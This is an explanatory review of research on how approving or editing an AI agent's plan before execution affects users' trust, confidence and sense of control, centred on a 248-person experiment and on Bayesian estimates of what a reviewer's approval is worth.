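# How approving an AI agent's plan affects trust and the sense of control

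## What does approving an agent's plan involve?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, calling on other software to do so. Agents book flights, move money, write code and build spreadsheets. Many first show the user a plan and wait for the user to approve it, change it or send it back. Plan approval is the user's decision to let the agent carry out the plan it has shown.

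Companies offer this step as a safeguard and a way for users to stay in control. But it could strengthen users' trust without making it more accurate. Psychologists have described how people tend to overestimate their influence over outcomes (the illusion of control), view an option more favourably once they have chosen it (choice-supportive bias) and value things more when they helped to make them (the IKEA effect). Any of these biases might make users more confident in a bad plan because they approved it. This is a hypothesis, and some evidence from experiments with agents points the other way.

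### From request to execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment with 248 people that used everyday tasks, including a currency exchange. In that task, the user gives the agent a bank login and asks it to buy 10,000 euros with dollars, then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent, which runs on OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5-turbo and works in a simulated bank, responds with a plan of two main steps. Step 1 is to log in to the account. Step 2, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", has sub-steps for buying the euros, checking the dollar balance, selling the dollars and confirming each deal.

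The user now reviews the plan. It includes every item of the request in a sensible order, but it is flawed, meaning it would not achieve what the user asked if carried out as written. The software turns each main step into exactly one action, and step 2 contains two. Unless the user changes the plan, the agent will log in, buy the 10,000 euros and stop without making the sale. To repair the plan, the user has to split step 2 using a button in the interface. A tutorial had explained the plan format to participants beforehand.

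The one-action rule is specific to this system, and a current agent might well handle the same plan. But the case shows why even a short, clear plan can be hard to review. A user who compares the plan with the request will find nothing missing, so to see the problem they also have to know something about how the agent will execute the plan.

A user who leaves the plan as it stands and moves on has in effect approved it. Execution then brings a second round of decisions. For each main step the agent displays the action it is about to take, with the values filled in, and the user can let it proceed, write feedback or specify another action by hand. If the result looks wrong, the user can have the step run again with a written correction. So there is still a chance to notice that only one transaction went through. (The experiment gave these powers over plan and execution to some participants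 and withheld them from others.)

### What a plan mode lets the user do

Users can take part in this sequence to very different degrees, and the least demanding is to only see the plan. In its default editing mode, the spreadsheet assistant Copilot in Excel writes a step-by-step plan and starts on it at once, without waiting for the user's approval. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* explains that the user can watch the reasoning and the edits appear, and can press Stop. A bank agent built this way would start buying euros while the user was still reading the plan.

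When a plan needs approval, the agent waits for the user to agree before carrying it out. This pause is central to the feature that companies call "plan mode". *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes plan mode as a way for users to keep control of an agent's actions, and see what it intends, by developing a plan before execution. Excel's plan mode waits until the user has reviewed and confirmed the approach. Coding agents do much the same, typically reading a project's files but not changing them until the user approves the plan.

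Approving a plan authorises different things in different products. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the usual choices are to approve the plan and let the agent continue in "auto mode", to approve it and check each edit, or to keep planning. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. One click can therefore both approve the plan and set how closely the user will supervise the work. The code editor VS Code has separate buttons for approving a plan without executing it and for approving it and starting work. Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* states that approving a plan and approving the agent's individual actions "are separate decisions".

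Approving a plan can also take very little effort, so a log of approvals is poor evidence that anyone read the plans. At Claude Code's approval prompt, users can approve the plan with the same key combination that switches between modes elsewhere. In xAI's coding agent, pressing "a" approves the plan, and the approval screen opens even when the plan is empty.

Co-editing, which means changing the plan by hand or by instruction, takes more effort from the user. Claude Code lets users tell the agent what to change or open the plan in a text editor. VS Code accepts direct edits and comments on particular lines, and blocks approval until all comments are sent. Visual Studio, which is a separate program from VS Code, saves each plan as a text file that the user can edit (Microsoft, 2026). *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (Microsoft, 2026) says users can "adjust the plan as needed". These descriptions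 seem to conflict with a June 2026 survey by Kumar and colleagues, which covered one spreadsheet agent and four coding agents, including Claude Code and VS Code, and recorded none that let users manipulate plan steps directly. Either the products have changed since, or the survey did not count editing a text file as direct manipulation, since it is less inviting than clicking on a step and changing it.

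Fewer tools let users revise a plan during execution, when they can see the first results and change the remaining steps accordingly. Kumar and colleagues built a prototype for Excel with a button that runs the plan only as far as a chosen step, and found this feature in none of the five products. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for scientists that goes further. Users assign each step to themselves or to the agent, correct intermediate results, rerun steps and rewrite what remains. Feng, Pu and colleagues object to tools that treat planning and execution as two rigid stages, because plans often need to change once some of the work is done. In the currency case, a tool that allowed this kind of revision would let the user see one purchase go through and then add the missing sale as a new step. Most plan modes offer something cruder, such as stopping the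 agent and planning again.

### Trust, reliance, confidence and control

A user reviewing the currency plan thinks and does at least five separate things, which are easy to lump together as trust.

Trust is the user's belief that the agent, or its plan, will produce the right result. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that He and colleagues draw on, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the person has something to lose. They distinguish this attitude from the beliefs that lead to it, whereas studies of plans mostly measure the belief that the outcome will be correct.

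Reliance is whether the user accepts, changes or rejects the agent's output. A user in a hurry may doubt the currency plan and approve it anyway. Another may think the plan is sound but still do the exchange by hand because the money is her savings. Lee and See give similar reasons why trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it: people run short of time, or find that engaging the machine takes more effort than it saves. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, so anyone who lets the unsplit plan run overrelies on it, whether or not they trusted it.

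Confidence is how sure someone is of a judgement, so we need to know which judgement is meant. A user who notices that step 2 wrongly combines two transactions can be highly confident that the plan will fail, and so have little trust in it. Another user may guess that the plan will probably work but feel quite unsure of his ability to read it.

Sense of control is the user's feeling of being able to steer what the agent does, while actual control is the degree to which the user's choices would change what it does. Suppose a user rewrites the sub-step for buying euros so that it asks for the best available exchange rate. She may well feel in charge. But the agent's purchase command for this task contained only an account number, a password, two currencies and an amount, so if those are the only values it accepts, her wording won't affect the purchase. Splitting step 2 feels like clerical work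 by comparison, but it determines whether the second transaction happens at all. Users can also feel in control without editing the plan. Kumar and colleagues heard participants praise the control that editing tools gave them, although hardly anyone had used the tools.

Actual control also depends on how much the plan spells out. Kumar and colleagues built a prototype plan mode for Excel and instructed it to write at most seven one-sentence steps, leaving out low-level details. During execution, it often made several changes to the spreadsheet for a single step. Users who approve such a plan settle the outline but leave the details to the agent. Microsoft promises users in its announcement that they are "staying in control of every change". Approving an outline doesn't give them that much control, though Excel also highlights the agent's changes so that users can inspect them afterwards.

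### Calibrated trust and how studies measure it

More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can actually do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) describe the same idea as a match between the system's perceived and actual trustworthiness. Calibrated trust in an agent's plans is therefore high for sound plans and low for flawed ones.

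Two other terms from Lee and See, resolution and functional specificity, matter as much here. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in a system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Functional specificity is the extent to which a person trusts particular functions of a system rather than the system as a whole. A user with high functional specificity might trust the agent to log in to a bank account but doubt its handling of paired transactions.

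Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. He and colleagues took theirs from a trust-in-automation questionnaire by Moritz Körber, with five-point scales for how reliable and competent the system seems, how understandable and predictable it is, what its developers intend, and how much the user trusts it overall. Other items recorded familiarity with such systems and a general tendency to trust them, so that the analysis could account for both. All of these items concern the agent or the person rather than a particular plan.

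For the plan they asked a yes/no question: did the user trust that executing this plan would give a correct outcome? Expert annotators rated the plan's quality from 1 to 5, and the two answers together gave a score for calibrated trust:

- 1 if the user trusted a plan rated 5, or distrusted a plan rated below 5
- 0 otherwise

A user who answers "yes" to the unsplit currency plan scores 0, and one who answers "no" scores 1. The measure is blunt because it doesn't distinguish a flawed plan that lacks one detail from one that ignores half the request, or a hesitant "yes" from an emphatic one. It is useful because it compares the user's judgement with a known fact about the same plan.

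A parallel score compared trust in the execution with whether the result was correct. Trust in a plan can be warranted even when trust in the agent's unaided execution of it is not. For a trip to Japan, the agent produced a sound plan but then selected the wrong route, which would also affect the hotel bookings.

Participants rated confidence separately on five-point scales, with one set of ratings for planning and one for execution. Reliance shows in behaviour, such as whether users repair a faulty step or override a wrong action. Studies of felt control ask people how well they could steer the tool. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, asked participants which of two versions they could steer better towards their goals. A questionnaire cannot measure actual control, so a researcher has to compare how the agent acts with and without the user's change.

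To judge whether a user's trust is well calibrated, researchers need to know, for each plan, whether the user trusted it and whether it would have worked. A general rating of the agent leaves this out. In the experiment by He and colleagues, three of the six tasks came with sound initial plans and three with flawed ones. Imagine that one user trusted only the three sound plans and another trusted only the three flawed ones. Both could give the agent the same middling score for reliability, even though the first user judged every plan correctly and the second judged none correctly. Both scores would even be fair, since half the agent's plans were sound. A study that collects only such ratings can show that trust rose, but not whether the rise was justified.

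## When does a review justify more confidence?

A review can reasonably increase trust. Someone who looks for flaws in a plan and finds none has learned something, because a reviewer is usually more likely to object to a flawed plan than to a sound one. How much they have learned depends on how good they are at finding flaws, and people often misjudge this ability.

### What finding no fault is worth

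Suppose that 70% of an agent's plans are sound, and that a user who reviews them catches half of the flawed ones but also objects to one sound plan in ten. Out of 100 plans, the user would pass 63 of the 70 sound ones and 15 of the 30 flawed ones, so 63 of the 78 plans that pass, or about 81%, would be sound. The user therefore has reason to be 70% confident that a plan is sound before reviewing it, and about 81% confident after finding no fault with it.

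This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let p be the probability, before the review, that the plan is sound. Let d be the detection rate, the share of flawed plans in which the reviewer finds a fault, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of sound plans to which the reviewer objects. Once the reviewer has found no fault, the probability that the plan is sound is:

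p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

If d falls to 0.1 and the rest stays the same, the reviewer passes 27 of the 30 flawed plans, so 63 of the 90 plans she passes are sound. That is 70%, the same share as before the review. Her approval gives no reason for more confidence, because she is as likely to object to a sound plan as to a flawed one. Finding no fault is evidence that a plan is sound only if d is greater than f.

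But if she believes she catches 80% of flawed plans, the same formula raises her confidence to 91%. Her reasoning is valid, but she has used the wrong catch rate. The 21 points above 70% are inflation, meaning confidence that the review did not justify.

Detection rates can be as low as 0.1. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. For a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it was wrong. If 70% of such assertions were correct, accepting one would justify raising confidence only to 71%. For a function called match_parens, participants caught 82% of the incorrect assertions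 but also rejected 82% of the correct ones, which again gives 71%. A high detection rate therefore adds little confidence when the reviewer also rejects most correct assertions. Each version received only about 14 judgements, so the figures for single functions are rough. Over the whole experiment, participants caught 49% of incorrect assertions (d = 0.49) and rejected 26% of correct ones (f = 0.26), which would justify a rise from 70% to 77%.

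The detection rate also depends on the flaw. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, cites an experiment in which experienced developers inspected a spreadsheet containing 14 errors. Fewer than 10% found each of the three hardest errors, while nearly 60% found the easiest. A user who only compares the currency plan with the request may be very good at noticing missing items but almost never catch the plan's actual flaw, the step that combines two transactions. Her review gives her good reason to believe that the plan covers the whole request, but not that the agent will carry out both transactions.

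A sound plan does not guarantee a correct result. He et al. found that the agent failed 235 of the 717 tasks for which its plan had the top quality rating. At that failure rate, a user who is rightly 81% sure of a plan should be only about 54% sure of the result, assuming that flawed plans never succeed. A better model than the one they used would narrow the gap between those two figures.

### Do people know how much they miss?

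*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 American adults. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. This suggests how often people check, but not how many mistakes they find. The evidence on whether people know their own detection rate is mostly indirect, and comes from comparing how sure people are of their judgements with how often they are right.

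Kaufman and Murali's programmers rated their confidence in each judgement at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Their ratings did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect assertions, or between correct and incorrect judgements.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with finished work from a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants completed six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code had a "silent defect", an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of defects fixed then rose from 28% to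 51%, but confidence remained almost as high for failures as for successes.

Participants had some sense of how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen of them caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught the defect. These ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's reviews, since people who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than those who didn't.

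Reviewers can also become more confident without catching more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology firm judged answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with the agent's usual record of its work, others with a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Yet when they missed an error, their average confidence in their verdict was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement, some of which were wrong, raised confidence. The size of this effect is very uncertain with so few participants, but we'd expect this pattern if the new display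 led people to believe they were catching more errors when they weren't.

Confidence can sometimes indicate accuracy. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues, 2026), about 500 people judged news headlines, and those who were surer of a specific judgement were more often right. People with more confidence in their general ability were more often wrong, though this result was less consistent when the researchers repeated the study. General confidence is the more worrying kind for the inflation in the example, because it is closer to a belief about one's own detection rate.

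Panko has a plausible explanation for such high confidence. People remember the errors they catch but don't know how many they miss. He reports that a single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors in a piece of software, and an average of 60% in spreadsheet experiments. Everyday use of AI does little to correct this impression. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 14% of participants were unsure whether a language model's fabrications had ever affected them. One had not noticed any but couldn't rule it out, and hardly anyone could without an independent check.

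Users may also start with too high a value of p, which a weak review would not correct. Mark Steyvers and his colleagues found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, according to UC Irvine (2025).

### When the reviewer also edits

A user who edits a plan changes the chance that it is sound. Let r be the repair rate, the share of flawed plans that editing makes sound, and h the damage rate, the share of sound plans that editing spoils. The chance of ending up with a sound plan is then:

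p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.7 again, h = 0.1 and r = 0.2, a user who reviews 100 plans spoils 7 of the 70 sound ones and repairs 6 of the 30 flawed ones. That leaves 69 sound plans, one fewer than before the review. To break even, the user would have to repair about 23% of the flawed plans. If 90% of the agent's plans were sound, the user would have to repair 90% of the flawed ones to offset the same damage rate. Users therefore need to be more careful about what they change when the agent is better.

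Repair is harder than detection, because the user has to notice the problem and then fix it properly. Novices who made charts with ChatGPT in *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) sometimes noticed a fault and failed to correct it. Damage happens too. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes laboratory teams in which a person worked with several AI agents. The person caught between 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents, and introduced other errors, mostly slips, misread status information and inaccurate estimates. (The agents also corrected each other, so the person may have had no chance to catch some of the rest.)

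Editing can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of medical record-keeping, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes produced by speech recognition. If these are shares of notes, most notes were flawed to begin with, which left fewer good ones that editing could make worse, and the reviewers must have fixed at least about 88% of the flawed ones. But the review cautions that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

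### Who approves a flawed plan

A competent reviewer will sometimes become more confident in a flawed plan. The reviewer who catches half of all flawed plans approves the other half. Each time, what he knows justifies raising his confidence that the plan is sound from 70% to 81%, so he is mistaken about the plan but not biased. We therefore can't tell whether approval distorts judgement from a single user who approves a flawed plan and feels more confident in it afterwards.

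People who approve a flawed plan are largely those who missed the flaw, so comparing their confidence with that of people who rejected it doesn't show whether approving raises confidence. Suppose 100 people review the same flawed plan. Fifty find a fault, and by Bayes' rule their confidence in the plan drops to 32%. The other 50 find nothing, and their confidence rises to 81%. If the first group rejects the plan and the second approves it, a survey will show that the approvers are 49 points more confident. Approving didn't cause that gap, because it existed before anyone made a decision. The same kind of selection complicates experiments in which people choose freely between options.

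The average over all 100 reviewers is more informative. It falls from 70% to 56%, because the drop among those who found the fault outweighs the rise among the others. The average confidence of reviewers who know their own d and f can never rise for flawed plans as a result of a review. It can rise if they overestimate d:

| | Average confidence in sound plans | Average confidence in flawed plans |
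|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 70% | 70% |
| After, if reviewers catch 50% of flawed plans and know it | 76% | 56% |
| After, if reviewers catch 10% but believe they catch 80% | 84% | 84% |

Trust has become more accurate in the second row but only stronger in the third. A study that used only sound plans would show trust rising in both cases, and researchers could easily mistake the third for a success.

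### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out what approval itself does, researchers would have to randomly choose who gets to approve. Everyone would first read a plan and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is to achieve what the user asked. One group would then keep looking at the plan, a second would decide whether to let the agent carry it out, and a third would make the same decision but could also edit the plan. After the same amount of time in each group, everyone would rate the original plan again. Half the plans would be sound and half flawed, and the researchers would know which.

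To avoid the selection problem, the comparison has to include everyone in each group, whether they approve or reject the plan. If ratings of flawed plans rise more in the approval group than among those who only look, being asked to approve has inflated trust. If they fall more, while ratings of sound plans hold steady or rise, having to decide has probably made people read more carefully. The editing group should also rate the plan after their changes, and the researchers would have to test that version too, because a user who has repaired a plan is right to trust it more. Giving a first rating could affect the second, for example if people want to appear consistent, so it would be worth having some participants skip the first.

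Researchers have used several parts of this design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used both error-free plans and plans with planted errors, such as missing or misordered steps, that looked like plausible misunderstandings of the task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants estimated an AI system's accuracy from 0 to 100 before and after every trial. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) combined before-and-after trust ratings with a decision to accept or reject each plan. But participants rated the planner, not the particular plan, and between the two ratings they received feedback on the plan, in some cases only whether it was correct, so a change in their trust could be a response to that feedback.

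## Does taking part in planning make trust more accurate?

He and colleagues tested this by letting some people edit an agent's plans while others could only read them. Those who could edit were no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones. They did not trust the agent more, though, and they were less confident about the planning, so the experiment gives little evidence that taking part inflates trust.

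### Who could change what

The 248 participants were in four groups. Sixty-three saw each plan before the agent carried it out but could change nothing, 64 could step in only during execution, 61 could edit only the plan, and 60 could do both. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of involvement in planning separately from that of involvement in execution.

Everyone did the same six simulated tasks in random order and was given the same starting plan for each task. The three sound plans covered setting alarms, booking return flights and arranging a trip to Japan. The flawed ones were the currency plan, a plan for paying off a credit card and a plan for booking a TV repair. In the credit card task, the user gave only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for looking up the full number. The TV plan ended with a step for notifying the user, but the agent had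 no action for doing that. In the run printed in the paper, the agent filed the repair request twice.

People with editing rights could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. They could also open a list describing every action available to the agent, which gave them enough information to work out that the TV plan's last step would achieve nothing. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 edited at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times.

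### Why editing might make users critical

He and colleagues predicted that people would have better calibrated trust in the plan if they could edit it, and better calibrated trust in the execution if they stepped in during it. They also predicted that each kind of involvement would improve results.

The researchers compared editing a plan to debugging. A person editing a plan has to ask what could go wrong at each step, as a programmer does when looking for a bug, and so should be slower to believe that a tidy plan will work. The researchers also argued that people who check every action during execution have more chances to catch the agent making a mistake, and that those who catch some will be more careful about trusting the outcome.

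The comparison with debugging gives weak support to the idea that editing an AI agent's plans makes trust more accurate. The dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) reports an experiment in which people did a debugging exercise with an AI system that detects deceptive reviews. They did not learn when to rely on the system and relied on it less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on. If editing plans has the same effect, we'd expect users to trust all plans less, including the sound ones, without their trust becoming more accurate.

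### Users trusted flawed plans as readily as sound ones

He and colleagues write their score for calibrated trust as a formula, in which quality is the experts' rating of the plan:

CT = I(trust = yes and quality = 5) + I(trust = no and quality < 5)

Here I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a plan was edited, its quality is measured on the edited version.

The score can change because the user's trust changes or because the plan does. In the alarm task, the user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday, except that Thursday's should move to 8:00 in the evening. The original plan is sound, so a user who trusts it unchanged makes the first term 1 and the second 0, for a score of 1. A second user deletes the step that cancels Thursday's morning alarm, thinking that the new evening alarm will replace it. The plan no longer does everything she asked, so its rating falls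 below 5. If she says she trusts it, both terms are 0 and so is her score. Both users said they trusted the plan, and the second scores worse only because she damaged it.

These are the average scores, with the groups named after the stages in which people could take part:

| Plan | Neither | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
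| Credit card (flawed) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| TV repair (flawed) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Alarms (sound) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Flights (sound) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Japan trip (sound) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| All six plans | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With three sound plans and three flawed ones, a person who trusts every plan scores 0.50, and a person who guesses at random scores the same on average. The participants' low scores on the flawed plans show that they were close to trusting every plan.

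When nobody has edited a flawed plan, a person can score 1 only by distrusting it, so the figures for flawed plans in the first two columns are the shares of people who distrusted them. Among people who could not edit the plans, 11% distrusted the currency plan, and the average across the three flawed plans was about 13%. They also distrusted about 13% of the sound plans. Because they were no more likely to distrust a flawed plan than a sound one, their trust in a plan was no evidence that it was sound.

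In the paper's abstract, He and colleagues write that users "can easily mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible. By "mistrust" they mean misplaced trust rather than the usual doubt. Elsewhere they describe plausible plans as misleading users into trusting an agent that is wrong.

He and colleagues also conclude that users' trust is well calibrated when the plan is good, and report a strong correlation (0.72) between a plan's quality and the calibration score. Most of that correlation comes from how the score is calculated, because anyone who trusts nearly every plan will score close to 1 on sound plans and close to 0 on flawed ones without having judged any of them. The correlation between plan quality and trust itself is 0.06.

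A further difficulty is that the trust question asked about the outcome, but the score depends on experts' ratings of the plan. The two can come apart, as the results for the 63 people who could change nothing show:

| Plan | Users who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed) | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card (flawed) | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair (flawed) | 90% | 44% |
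| Alarms (sound) | 94% | 95% |
| Flights (sound) | 87% | 98% |
| Japan trip (sound) | 81% | 6% |

The credit card plan usually worked despite its missing step, so most people who trusted it were right about the outcome but still scored 0. People who trusted the Japan trip plan were marked correct even though the agent nearly always picked the wrong route. Scoring trust against outcomes would change the marks for these two plans but wouldn't make users look much more discerning, because their trust varied only between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. The clearest example is the currency plan, which almost nine in ten people trusted although it was flawed by either standard.

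In the same group, only 11% distrusted the agent's plan for the currency task, but 48% distrusted its execution. None of them had edited or overridden anything. Presumably many noticed that only one of the two transactions had gone through. For this task, people seem to have learned far more from watching the agent act than from reading its plan.

### What editing did to the plans

Editing raised the currency plan's average quality from 2.0 to 2.3 among people who could edit only the plan, and to 2.4 among those who could also step in during execution. The success rate rose from zero to 10% and 13%, respectively. Only about 14 of these 121 people repaired the plan, even though a tutorial had explained the rule it broke. Stepping in during execution could not make up for a missed repair because nobody could add a step by then, so the success rate stayed at zero among people who could act only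 during execution.

The three plans that started out sound all got worse. The alarm plan declined the most, from a perfect 5.0 to 4.3 and 4.8, and its success rate also fell. The TV plan got worse too, although fixing it meant deleting one step.

Based on the published totals, there were 27 fewer sound plans after editing than before. The 248 participants started with 744 sound plans, three each, and 717 plans had the top rating after editing. If users repaired about 14 flawed plans, they must have spoiled about 41 of the 363 sound plans they could edit, or one in nine. If they repaired more, they must also have spoiled more.

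Deletion is a likely cause, since it made up more than half of all additions, deletions and splits. Deleting a step also removed everything listed under it, and participants asked for an undo function. One complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed". People who felt that way may have cut details the agent needed.

This damage affects the calibration scores. He and colleagues found a significant effect of editing on calibrated trust only for the alarm plan, where the scores fell from 0.94 and 0.97 to 0.80 and 0.90. They conclude that involvement harmed calibration in this task. But some of these users, like the imagined user above, probably broke the plan and still trusted it as much as anyone else did. Their trust was misplaced, so the lower score is fair, but it doesn't show that editing changed how much they trusted the plan.

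Involvement in execution was more useful in one task, the Japan trip. Users who could override the agent's choice of route raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, though most still ended up with the wrong route. Calibrated trust in the execution ranged only from 0.64 to 0.66 across the groups. Over all six tasks, people who could take part in both stages succeeded most often (56%) and those who could edit only the plan least often (47%), but these differences were not statistically significant. Overall, the evidence therefore supported none of the four predictions.

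### Less confidence, the same trust

At the end of the experiment, participants' trust in the agent averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 out of 5 on the questionnaire's four scales. Involvement made no significant difference on any scale. People who had spent half an hour or more correcting an agent trusted it about as much as people who had only watched.

People who could edit plans were significantly less confident about the planning than people who could change nothing, and people who could step in during execution were less confident about the execution. The planning result is the opposite of what we'd expect if taking part in planning made users surer of the agent's plans.

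It isn't clear what people's confidence ratings referred to. He and colleagues do not give the wording of the question in their account of the measures. They interpret the result in one place as lower confidence in the planning stage, and in another as lower confidence in users' own decisions. These are different findings. A user who has just split a step in the currency plan may be confident that the agent planned badly, or doubt that she split the step in the right place, or both. Someone who could not change the plan had made no decisions about it, so the groups may have been rating different things.

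People who took part in planning also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. One participant called the planning "really challenging" and admitted mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine". The strain of planning could make people less sure of themselves even if they learn nothing about the plan.

A drop in confidence would show better calibration only if it were larger for flawed plans than for sound ones, and the published analysis does not separate the two. Across all groups, confidence in the planning correlated only weakly with plan quality (0.14) and much more strongly with how risky the task felt (−0.53). People seem to have been less confident when money was involved, whether or not the plan was good.

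### Could the design have hidden a benefit?

Differences in risk also make it harder to compare trust in sound and flawed plans. All three flawed plans were for tasks that nine people in a pilot study had rated as riskier than the three tasks with sound plans. A cautious user who trusts the agent less with money than with alarms would therefore appear to be detecting flaws, even if they had noticed none.

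This bias would have made the participants look better at judging plans than they were, so it can't explain why they did so badly. We can estimate its size from the published correlations. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.29 with trust in the plan and −0.14 with plan quality. Trust and quality had a correlation of 0.06, which falls to about 0.02 when perceived risk is held constant (a partial correlation). The little discernment the participants showed may have been only caution about risky tasks. Because risk and plan quality overlapped, we also don't know whether editing would have helped people with a flawed plan for a task that felt harmless.

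The experiment was large enough to detect a useful overall effect. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, so with 127 people who couldn't edit and 121 who could, a true difference in average calibration of more than about 0.04 is unlikely. That is equivalent to each person judging about an extra quarter of a plan correctly out of six. The average could still hide two smaller changes that cancel out. Among people who could edit, scores were about 0.03 higher on flawed plans and about 0.04 lower on sound plans. We'd expect roughly this pattern if editing made people more doubtful about everything, as the debugging exercise did, but the spoiled and repaired plans could also explain it.

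A more serious objection is that editing was optional. Seventeen of the 121 people with editing tools never changed a plan, and others may have changed only one. The experiment therefore measures the effect of offering the tools, which is also what most products do. It doesn't show how much trust would have changed if people had had to work through every step.

Another experiment in the dissertation comes closer to that. He had 233 people check factual claims with the help of an AI system that was right about 70% of them. Some saw only its final verdict, others also saw its intermediate steps, and others had to judge each step before deciding. He measured how well people held on to a correct first answer when the AI's advice was wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.73 for people who saw no steps, 0.47 for those who saw them and 0.65 for those who had to judge them. Having to judge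 the steps undid much of the harm from seeing them, but it did not leave people better off than seeing only the verdict. When people were also asked to rate the evidence for every step, the score fell to 0.46. Although the experiment measured reliance rather than trust, and the steps belonged to a fact-check instead of a plan for future action, the results give little reason to think that compulsory editing would have made the prediction about trust come true.

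He and colleagues made two decisions about the data that made involvement look slightly better than it was, so neither can have hidden a benefit of editing. They removed four participants as outliers for producing more than three low-quality plans. Only one of the six original plans was that poor, so these participants must have made others worse by editing them. When they analysed involvement in execution, they also left out the tasks in which editing had made the plan worse.

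The stakes were low as well. Nobody could lose real money, and participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result, up to 60 pence in total. They earned nothing for answering the trust question accurately. People might read a plan more carefully if the agent were about to move their own savings.

The model's age matters less for trust in the plans, since everyone judged the same six texts, than for how well the plans were carried out. Almost half of the failures with top-rated plans came from actions that the simulated system could not run, and a newer agent would presumably make fewer such mistakes. The bigger limitation is that the experiment had many participants but only three flawed plans, each with a technical fault related to how this agent turned steps into actions. People might judge a plan much more accurately if it booked the wrong city, and less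 accurately if it rested on a false assumption they shared.

Participants with more experience of language models trusted the agent more, but their trust in the plans was no better calibrated. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the execution had succeeded.

### Did editing inflate trust?

Among people who could neither edit nor refuse the plan, nearly nine in ten trusted one that could not work. They had only read the plan, so this figure is not evidence that approval inflates trust. Their trust may have been high because the plans looked so orderly.

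The results show no sign that editing inflated trust in flawed plans, which would have appeared as lower distrust among people with editing tools. The credit card and TV plans offer the best test, because their average quality did not improve and few users can have repaired them. Distrust of the credit card plan was 21% and 11% in the groups without editing tools, and about 20% and 17% in the groups with them. For the TV plan, it was 10% and 3% without the tools, and about 10% and 7% with them. The test is weak, however, because 87% of people already trusted flawed plans, which left little room for trust to rise on a yes/no question.

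The currency plan shows how letting people edit a plan can seem to inflate their trust when it hasn't. Of the 61 people who could edit only the plan, about 8 scored 1. If six of those eight had repaired the plan and then rightly trusted it, only two of the other 55, or 4%, distrusted the flawed version, compared with 11% in the group that could change nothing. The share would be lower because people who noticed the flaw and repaired it had dropped out of the comparison. Counting everyone who either repaired or distrusted the plan gives 13%, close to the original 11%.

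The experiment also didn't test the effect of approval separately, because nobody was asked to approve a plan or able to reject one. People with editing tools could change a plan or leave it alone, and the agent carried it out either way. The researchers recorded trust in each plan only once, so we can't tell whether anyone's trust rose after they left a plan unchanged.

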